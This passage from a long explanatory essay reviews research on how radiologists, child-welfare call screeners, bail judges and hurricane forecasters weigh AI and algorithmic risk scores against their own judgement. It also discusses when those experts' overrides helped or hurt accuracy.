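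In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the output of an AI tool, which gave no reasons. The output differed from their opinion in most of the cases Lebovitz and colleagues saw. Radiologists can ask a colleague who disagrees what he or she noticed, but they couldn't question the AI, so they could only go back to the evidence. How much that helped depended on the department.

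### Three departments in one hospital

Chest radiologists look for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. A CT scan shows the chest as a stack of thin slices. A nodule appears as a small white circle among hundreds of others that are normal tissue or bone. The AI tool drew a ring around each suspected nodule. It regularly left out spots the radiologist had picked, and even more often marked spots the radiologist hadn't.

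The radiologists investigated these marks by scrolling through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule ends abruptly. They also changed the contrast and checked earlier scans to see whether a spot had grown. One radiologist found three marks he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool stopped working one afternoon, another radiologist put her case aside, phoned a technician and only reluctantly finished the report without it.

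Breast radiologists had a similar tool for mammograms, but they usually dismissed its marks after a quick look. They assessed over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Many of the marks were on things they had already seen and considered harmless, such as scars or calcium deposits that hadn't changed for years. They also wouldn't cancel a biopsy of a worrying spot just because the tool hadn't marked it. One radiologist said the tool was better than she was at picking up tiny calcium deposits, but that many of these didn't matter.

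In the children's department, the AI estimated bone age, which helps doctors decide whether to give growth hormone to a child who is growing slowly. Radiologists estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one picture for each year of age. The tool gave its estimates in years and months, such as 11 years 8 months, and the radiologists couldn't understand how it could be so exact. One radiologist put a boy's bone age at 8 or 9, while the tool's estimate was nearly 10. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer. In published tests, the tool had matched specialists' judgements of normal and abnormal bone age in over 95% of cases. The department had been keen to use it, but its radiologists rarely changed their minds because of it.

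Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' checks "AI interrogation practices" and suggest three reasons why only that department used them. The chest radiologists worried about overlooking a nodule, and the tool made them more certain that they hadn't. They were under less time pressure than the breast radiologists. A CT scan also offers many ways to examine a suspicious spot, whereas a hand X-ray is a single flat picture. With only three departments, the study can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

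None of the three tools gave reasons, so a lack of reasons can't be enough to make experts ignore a model. The chest radiologists could make up for the missing reasons because their tool marked a place on the scan, which they could check using their practice at telling nodules from blood vessels. An expert can do little with "11 years 8 months" except compare it with their own estimate. The breast tool also marked places, but it raised so many false alarms, and the radiologists had so little time, that they didn't think the marks were worth checking.

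Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, so seniority doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The study didn't measure whether the chest radiologists' diagnoses improved, and the breast radiologists may have been right to ignore most of the marks. In one case, though, following the tool might have saved a patient a visit. A breast radiologist called the patient back because of a spot the tool hadn't marked, and a colleague then judged the spot harmless.

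### An accurate AI that did not help

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to measure how accurately 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both.

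The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding, without reasons. It did not use the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, so only the radiologists could use that information. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues counted a finding as present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with those specialists.

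By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Their estimates were 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could make good use of information that the AI didn't have.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when they gave a finding almost no chance of being present, but reduced it when they were in the uncertain middle range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and made those who had been confident that a finding was absent less accurate. Someone who combined the evidence correctly might learn little from an uncertain prediction, but it shouldn't make them less accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined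 the AI's evidence with their own.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The correct rule is easiest to follow in odds. A 10% chance of disease is odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more common it is in patients who have the disease than in patients who don't. The rule is:

Final odds = starting odds × strength of own evidence × strength of the AI's evidence, given what the reader has already seen

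Suppose 10% of similar patients have a disease, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The shadow raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. The AI then gives the disease a high probability. If this were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by six, to 18:9, or a 67% chance.

But the AI's prediction comes from the same X-ray and partly reflects the same shadow. Suppose that among patients with such a shadow, a high AI prediction is only three times as common in those who have the disease as in those who don't. The correct odds are then 9 to 9, or 50%. A radiologist who arrives at 67% has counted some of the evidence from the shadow twice.

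Agarwal and colleagues tested several rules against the radiologists' real estimates. In the rule that fitted best, radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, but also give it too little weight:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(odds from own evidence) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence, treated as independent)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Evidence counts in full at a weight of 1 and not at all at a weight of 0. At a weight of 0.26, evidence worth 6 to 1 counts as only about 1.6 to 1. The 0.88 also moves the radiologist's own odds slightly towards even. The table shows the result of each rule for the example.

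| How the radiologist uses the AI's prediction | Strength given to it | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 to 1 | 25% |
| Counts it in full, as if it were independent | 6 to 1 | 67% |
| Counts only what it adds | 3 to 1 | 50% |
| Follows the rule that best fits real radiologists | about 1.6 to 1 | about 38% |

In this case the two errors work against each other, and the radiologist moves in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight would not by itself make its predictions harmful, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction. Their explanation of the harm therefore depends on the second error.

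Suppose again that 10% of patients have the disease. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 70%, and the AI's prediction is 30%. The prediction is already based partly on the shadow, so the radiologist may have good reason to lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will raise the estimate instead, because 30% is well above 10%. In 22.5% of the assessments, treating the AI's evidence as independent would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction, and in those cases the radiologists became less accurate when they saw the prediction.

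This mistake is hard to avoid when the AI gives only a probability. To judge how much the AI adds, a radiologist needs to know whether its prediction comes from the shadow they have already noticed or from something elsewhere in the lungs. Showing the reasons for the prediction might help, but the experiment didn't test this.

Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its output, but the radiologists still gave the AI too little weight. This counts against the view, held by some people including a leader of AI research at the hospital in Lebovitz and colleagues' study, that experts don't need a model's reasons if they know it performs well. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that developers should design medical AI so that clinicians can understand how it arrives at its recommendations and engage with them critically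 when deciding whether to change their own judgement. The chest radiologists managed some of this critical engagement without an explanation, but they needed extra time and a detailed scan.

If radiologists can't learn to avoid the two errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The AI would decide cases where it was confident that a finding was absent, and radiologists would take the uncertain ones. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol also argued for separate roles in an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). But Rajpurkar, whose company makes a system that detects many conditions at once, told Radiology Today that the evidence of bias comes from fairly narrow tools and that broader systems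 like his company's might work better with radiologists.

### Who gained from the AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data on 140 of these radiologists to find out which ones the AI helped. Its effect varied widely, reducing one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale and increasing another's by 1.3. Without the AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

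Radiologists with more than six years of experience, the median, gained no more or less from the AI than less experienced ones. Specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before made no clear difference either. Yu and colleagues found a gap of 0.83 points between the half of the radiologists who gained most and the half who gained least, the gap that perfect prediction would have given. When they used all three characteristics to predict who would gain more, those predicted to gain more gained 0.02 points less than the rest.

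The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more. Predictions within 20 points of the correct figure slightly reduced the radiologists' error, while the few that were more than 80 points off increased it by about 17 points. This suggests that the radiologists often couldn't recognise a bad prediction, whatever their experience.

Other studies have found that experience matters, but some of them measured something different. The mammogram experiment, for example, tested how well people resisted wrong suggestions, while Yu and colleagues measured the combined effect of good and bad predictions. Experience can make people more likely to reject both bad and good advice, as it did with the dermatologists, and the two effects can cancel out. Yu and colleagues also studied professional radiologists rather than beginners with a few months of practice, and the first year of practice may make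 more difference than the next ten.

Luck can also create a false link between skill and gains from AI. A radiologist who has an unlucky run of cases without AI will look weak, then seem to improve with AI when their luck returns to normal. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more when Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but there was no longer a reliable link when they used separate sets of cases for the two measurements.

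Small studies can produce conflicting results by chance. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* (2025) had only two readers. The reader with 26 years of experience improved significantly with AI, but the one with 15 years did not, perhaps because that reader was already more accurate. In *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024), radiologists with little experience improved most, but the overall rise in accuracy, from 75.4% to 78.3%, was small enough to be due to chance.

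Two reviews that pool many studies don't settle whether junior or senior clinicians gain more from AI. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026) found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists reading three-dimensional mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) found that, among clinicians using AI, juniors were less accurate than seniors after adjusting for the type of scan. Experience therefore still affected accuracy with AI, but this comparison doesn't measure how much either group gained from it.

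How well radiologists know their own limits may be a better predictor of how much they gain from AI than their years of experience. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists and compared their average confidence without AI with their accuracy. Among radiologists who were about equally accurate, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy gained more from AI. This fits Sieck and Arkes's finding that people used an equation more once they had learned how overconfident they were.

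Martin also found that less accurate radiologists gained more, once the analysis allowed for this gap. Both differences were small, between about 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points for typical variation among radiologists, but the average gain was itself only 0.5 points. That average covers a broader set of findings than the two in Agarwal and colleagues' main analysis. The evidence is fairly fragile, since neither link was statistically significant in a smaller sample of 140 radiologists.

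### After several years with the same tool

The radiologists in these experiments had little time to get used to the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied an American hospital system that began using AI in 2019 to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the tool flags a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows a key image with a heat map over the suspicious area, so radiologists know where to look even though they don't get a full explanation.

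Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. At first they rejected about 30% of its flags, but by the second year only about 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have become less careful about checking them. The agreement figures can't show which, because the study had no independent record of which scans showed a clot.

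Follow-up scans give only a little more information. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged. In 54% of these later scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

The system also recorded how often radiologists moved the mouse over the AI's key image. Those who did so for about a quarter of its alerts agreed with its flags most often, 91% of the time. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely did so and among those who did so for nearly half of the alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely hovered over the image mostly bypassed the AI, while those who hovered most often examined its flags closely. If so, radiologists with the same override rate may be doing very different things,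 as the breast and chest radiologists did.

Experience had no clear effect here either. Radiologists who had finished medical school at least 21 years earlier agreed with 81% of the flags, compared with 87% for those who had finished 6 to 10 years earlier, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The hospital data therefore offer little support for the view of a retired nurse interviewed for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* (Rainey, McFadden and Gill, 2026), who expected people who had worked with chest X-rays for 40 years to distrust AI. Individual radiologists differed much more than the experience groups did. Even after five years, some rejected about half of the AI's flags while others accepted nearly all.

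Doctors who are unsure about an AI's output can sometimes order another test before they accept or override it. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) gave 231 emergency doctors in Turkey an online test with 20 chest X-rays. Half of the patients had a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The doctors gave their opinion, then saw the output of an AI tool that the researchers' hospital already used. The tool drew a box around a suspected pneumothorax and gave a confidence score.

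Doctors answered 339 times that there was no pneumothorax on the X-rays with subtle signs. After seeing the AI's alert, they chose to order a CT scan in 62% of these cases. The alert made doctors at every level of seniority more likely to order a scan. However, Cırıl and colleagues used only X-rays on which the AI was right, so their results can't show whether senior doctors are better at dismissing false alarms. The doctors also ordered more scans for patients without a pneumothorax, even though the AI had marked nothing on their X-rays. This may be partly because the questions before and after the AI's output were worded differently.

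## Child-welfare screeners and judges with risk scores

Judges and child-welfare screeners who overrule a risk score may never find out whether they were right, because their own decision can prevent them from seeing the outcome. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. If a child-welfare office doesn't investigate a report, it may hear nothing more about the family, whether or not the child is safe. A doctor who doubts an AI's output, by contrast, can often order another test to find out who was right. Researchers studying whether judges' and screeners' overrides help have to account for the missing outcomes.

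### A score for reports about children

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, but the screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate suspected neglect and other less severe concerns. Since August 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report.

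The model uses county records on the people named in the report, including any earlier contact with child welfare, the criminal courts, public benefits and mental-health services. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would be placed outside the home. Screeners saw the highest score that any child in the report received on either prediction. The county later dropped the first prediction, because people may report a family repeatedly for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect. The score now reflects the chance that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

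At first, a placement score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", though a supervisor could still overrule it. The county's Department of Human Services describes newer rules in a review of research on the tool (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). A score of 18 to 20 now makes an investigation the default if the household includes a child under 16. A score of 1 to 12 makes no investigation the default if all the children are at least seven. In both cases the screener sees a high-risk or low-risk label instead of the number. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The investigators who visit families never see the score. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County DHS), describes the tool as in use.

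### Wrong scores on the screen

Until February 2019, some of the displayed scores were wrong. A software fault often gave the model a zero where the county's records showed something else, such as earlier contact with child welfare. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low.

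*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed the score less when it was wrong. The study recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with staff decisions up to December 2017. The table gives approximate results for reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

| Correct score | Reports that staff investigated | Investigated reports that led to a child-welfare case |
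|---|---|---|
| Higher than the displayed score | almost 60% | more than half |
| Equal to or lower than the displayed score | about 30% | 15% |

If the screeners had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. The last column gives some independent support for their decisions, because the investigators who decided whether to open a case had not seen the score. Staff also investigated reports that should have been mandatory to investigate at about the same rate regardless of the score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

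They were less successful when the displayed score was too high. They investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory and 57% of those wrongly marked. At lower scores, an overestimate made little difference to what they did. Staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit. An earlier report that the score has left out may also be easier to notice than a score that is too high for no visible reason.

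The screeners may not have realised that anything was wrong. Someone who reads the records and gives the score only some weight will tend to reach a judgement closer to the correct score than to a faulty one. This is an advantage of leaving the decision to people, but it depends on them having another way to get the information. The screeners did give the score some weight. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they began using the tool, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% among reports that met the rule for a mandatory investigation.

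De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff coped with the fault because they had learned to do the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 who had started later. Among otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for newer ones. A score of 20 rather than 1 therefore raised the chance by about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for newer ones.

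So the experienced staff followed the score slightly less than newer staff did, as the national-security professionals and dermatologists did with their advice, but they were no better at compensating when it was wrong. When the score shown was too low on a report without the mandatory mark, senior screeners were about 14 percentage points more likely to investigate than when it was correct, and newer screeners were about 15 points more likely. Access to the right records seems to have mattered more than experience of working without the tool.

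The senior screeners also investigated more reports than the newer ones at the same score. They may have been more cautious, or they may have had more worrying cases, since supervisors said they sometimes gave complex reports to experienced staff. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good record of which children were harmed, so they could not tell which group made better decisions.

### What the caller says

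Screeners spend about 25 to 35 minutes on each call, including the paperwork, and they hear things that no county database contains. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed them for a 2022 study that Allegheny County DHS summarises in its review. The screeners used the details of the allegation to work out what was probably happening in the family and why, then decided on that basis whether to rely on the score. For example, a caller might have seen a child alone in the street that morning, while the score depends on agencies' past records of the family.

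Screeners also disagreed with how the model used information that they could see themselves. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a research lab's summary of another study of the tool, describes a screener who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. In this screener's view, a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That may be right about a particular family, but the model's designers chose records that had predicted what happened to earlier children, so a screener who always ignores old convictions could be missing useful evidence.

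The screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed didn't know which records the model used or how much each one counted. Some ran it again with slightly different details to see how the score changed. Without knowing what goes into the score, it is hard to combine it with other evidence, as it was for the radiologists who counted the same shadow twice. For example, a screener who learns that a parent has been in drug treatment can't tell whether the score already reflects it. Some screeners also felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it, so they may have accepted some scores they thought were wrong.

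Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, gave similar reasons for disregarding a similar tool. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports, some of which had a score. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in between. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past or lacked context. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and both scores were high.

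The caseworkers had some reason not to be swayed. Even a child with the top score of 20 had only a 35% chance of being placed outside the home within two years, and a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance. A middling score is therefore little help in deciding what to do with a particular report.

### Racial gaps with and without staff discretion

Many critics of the Allegheny tool feared that it would reproduce racial bias in the records it learned from. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that the screeners' decisions produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than following the algorithm alone would have. The screeners may not have been trying to reduce the gap. Ignoring an old prison sentence, for instance, could narrow it if Black parents are more likely to have one on record.

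The county, however, credits the tool with reducing racial gaps. Its review cites a study of the highest-risk reports, which found that Black children's investigation rate was 10.6 percentage points higher than white children's before the tool was introduced and 1.8 points higher afterwards. This study compares staff who have the tool with staff who had no tool, whereas the other finding compares them with the tool alone, so both can be true. Staff and the tool together may have produced a smaller gap than either would have alone. But a smaller gap doesn't show whether staff investigated the right families.

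The software fault also distorted the figures on race. It made scores too high more often for white children than for Black children, so staff who partly corrected for the errors would have appeared biased to anyone who trusted the displayed scores. At the same displayed score, staff investigated reports about Black children more often than reports about white children. Once Cheng and Chouldechova allowed for the errors, they found no significant link between race and the decision to investigate.

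### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city used a simple points system to score each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and, separately, on the risk of arrest for a new crime. It recommended jail for the about 16% of defendants who scored 6 on the second scale.

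Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to jail. Angelova and colleagues studied an unnamed city from October 2016 to March 2020, when it stopped using the tool because of the pandemic. They describe the stop as temporary.

A judge may override the algorithm just because he or she is more lenient than its designers. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

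Effect of a judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. Court records contain the misconduct rate under the judge's decisions but not the rate under the algorithm's, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done.

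Angelova and colleagues estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, a little over 80% of defendants. Within a given shift, the court assigned defendants to judges more or less by chance, so different judges dealt with similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone in the recommended group, and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. They repeated the method for other cut-off scores to cover stricter and more lenient judges.

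Suppose a judge also releases a little over 80% of defendants, and 16% of those released commit misconduct. That rate is about two percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been. The same method gives a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. A court that released people at random would expect that rate however many it released, so the judge has also done worse than chance.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the real judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than random choice, although the second figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

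The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 (15.9%) committed misconduct. If the judges had released all 100, an estimated 15 or so would have committed misconduct. Jailing the other 17 therefore prevented misconduct by roughly one or two people.

These results depend on extrapolating to people whom many judges did not release. In a more cautious version, Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour among everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

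### The judges who did better

The other 10%, or about six judges, made better decisions than the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too (the correlation was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise). But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the six. So to find out what good judges had in common, Angelova and colleagues studied a larger group, every judge with more than a 10% chance of having beaten the algorithm, which probably included some who did worse than it.

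The better group did not differ significantly from the rest in years of experience or in how often they overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. This was the only clear difference among the eight characteristics the researchers tested, so it could easily be a coincidence.

The better and weaker judges used the algorithm's inputs in almost the same way. They differed in how they used private information, such as details in a defendant's report that didn't count towards the score. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely than the better judges to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people about whom court staff had added a warning, although both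 did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges also gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

The better judges also set different conditions for release. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to require money bail, 9 points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions, and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, part of these judges' success came from helping people after release, which the study would count as skill at predicting who was safe to release.

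### Why the screeners look better than the judges

The screeners seem to have used their discretion well and most of the judges badly, but the two studies tested them differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly asked whether the screeners' decisions were closer to the corrected score than to the faulty one. Nobody can beat a working model by that standard, because every departure from the corrected score counts as a mistake. Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a working algorithm and measured what defendants did. The screeners might have done worse than a working score, and the judges might have coped well with a score that ignored a defendant's earlier arrests, since their reports listed those arrests.

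Private information probably also explains some of the difference. A screener talks to the caller and can search the county's records. The judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Much of what they read was already in the score. A few judges beat the algorithm, which shows that the rest of the report contained something useful, but most judges made worse decisions when they tried to use it.

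Judges and screeners both get poor feedback on their decisions. A judge may hear about people who commit crimes after release but never learns which of the people kept in jail would have behaved well. A screener who turns down a report will hear about the family again only if somebody makes another report. This may be why experience gave no clear advantage in either job.

The feedback that does reach judges can also mislead them. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges' decisions changed after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial on another charge. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the crime was not evidence about the next defendant. Yet over the next four shifts, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer people, while the better judges hardly changed.

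Officials may also be protecting themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to jail someone. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Recommendations to release may also protect judges. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without algorithmic recommendations, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks that recommendations change the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. The veterans in the Indian IT department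 similarly worried about who would answer for an outage.

### When the official has other aims

Misconduct is a reasonable measure of bail decisions in this city because the law lets its judges consider nothing else. Sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia judges who received risk scores at sentencing departed from the scores' recommendations to be lenient towards younger defendants. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often. But a judge may also think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, or has more to lose from prison. Researchers who counted only new crimes would classify this leniency as a mistake.

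Defenders of discretion can therefore reply that outcome measures leave out much of what officials are trying to achieve. The reply also applies to screeners, and to recruiters with a deadline for filling jobs. The Allegheny score predicts a child's removal from home, but a screener may want an investigation because it could get the family help, or may decide against one because another has just finished. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that staff are not expected to follow the score in every case, partly for reasons like these. If an investigation leads to support that keeps a child safely at home, the screener's concern would look mistaken on a measure based on removals.

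The reply is less convincing for the bail judges. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes, or only violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, which makes it less likely that judges were giving up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally, though about a third of judges did produce smaller racial gaps than the algorithm. It is also hard to think of a legitimate aim that would explain jailing more people because an unrelated defendant had committed a violent crime.

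Records of overrides are sometimes unreliable. Angèle Christin's fieldwork in criminal courts describes staff who ignored risk scores or worked around them. Eiermann and colleagues cite her work with Sarah Brayne on tactics such as foot-dragging, and cite Stevenson and Doleac on officials who appear to use a score without changing how they decide. A judge in such a court who never looks at the score will still make decisions that match it in many cases, and the data will show those decisions as acceptances.

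## Hurricane forecasters and AI weather models

A forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path, so forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center in Miami can see within days how far off they were. Anyone else can too, because the Center publishes every forecast. A bail judge, by contrast, never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The forecasters get something close to the fast, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought people need before they can trust their intuition. They can also see how each model did on the same storm, so they have an unusually good chance to learn when to follow one.

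### From many models to one forecast

Every six hours, the Center forecasts the position of each storm's centre and the strength of its winds at eight times between 12 hours and five days ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain how forecasters make these forecasts. They have about three hours and a long list of models. Some models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, while others, called consensus aids, combine the results of several models. One of the best, the corrected consensus, weights models by their past performance and tries to correct their usual errors.

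Forecasters use their own judgement for at least three tasks. They use aircraft, radar and satellite data to work out how strong and well organised the storm is now, decide which models suit it, and decide how far to move from the forecast the Center issued six hours earlier. Dan Brown, who heads the Center's operations division, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one cycle to the next, so specialists use their experience to choose between them and blend them.

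After the season, the Center compares every forecast with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. It also calculates skill:

Skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses data on past storms and the current one, but not on the surrounding atmosphere. Its error shows how hard the storms were to forecast. In 2025, the Center's five-day forecasts of wind speed in Atlantic storms were off by 20.4 knots on average, 50% more than in the previous five years. But the baseline's error rose by 90%, so the forecasters' skill increased from 32% to 46%. Forecasters who saw only their own average error might have thought they were getting worse.

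In Arkes and colleagues' report-card experiment, feedback after each case led people to depart from the best rule. The Center's scores compare forecasters with models across the same hundreds of forecasts, so a single large error should matter less.

### DeepMind's first two seasons

The Center began using AI models in its forecasts in late June 2025. The most successful came from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It learned from weather data going back to 1940 and from records of past storms, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry. It starts from a European weather centre's picture of the current atmosphere and makes its forecasts without solving physical equations. In 2025 it produced up to 50 different forecasts for each storm, and the scores below are for their average.

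The Center's director, Michael Brennan, told FOX Weather that this would be a year to "take in and evaluate" AI guidance (*Bryan Norcross discusses how AI will become critical forecasting tool*, 2025). The consensus aids did not yet include that guidance, so forecasters had to decide for themselves how much weight to give it.

The table gives the average errors that Cangialosi and colleagues report for 2025, with the official forecast first and DeepMind's second. Track errors are in nautical miles (one is about 1.15 ordinary miles) and wind errors are in knots (nautical miles per hour).

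| Hours ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic wind | Eastern Pacific wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 / 19.6 | 18.0 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 36 | 41.9 / 34.8 | 35.2 / 34.5 | 11.7 / 11.2 | 9.3 / 10.0 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 60 | 62.2 / 50.8 | 46.7 / 42.0 | 14.1 / 13.5 | 10.1 / 12.8 |
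| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official ones between one and three days ahead, but there was little difference at four and five days. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind had no advantage on the first day, but its track errors were 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five. The forecasters predicted wind speed about as well as DeepMind in the Atlantic and better than DeepMind at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

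The five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same few storms, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the track results contradict Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, who says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that the official forecast surpasses any individual model.

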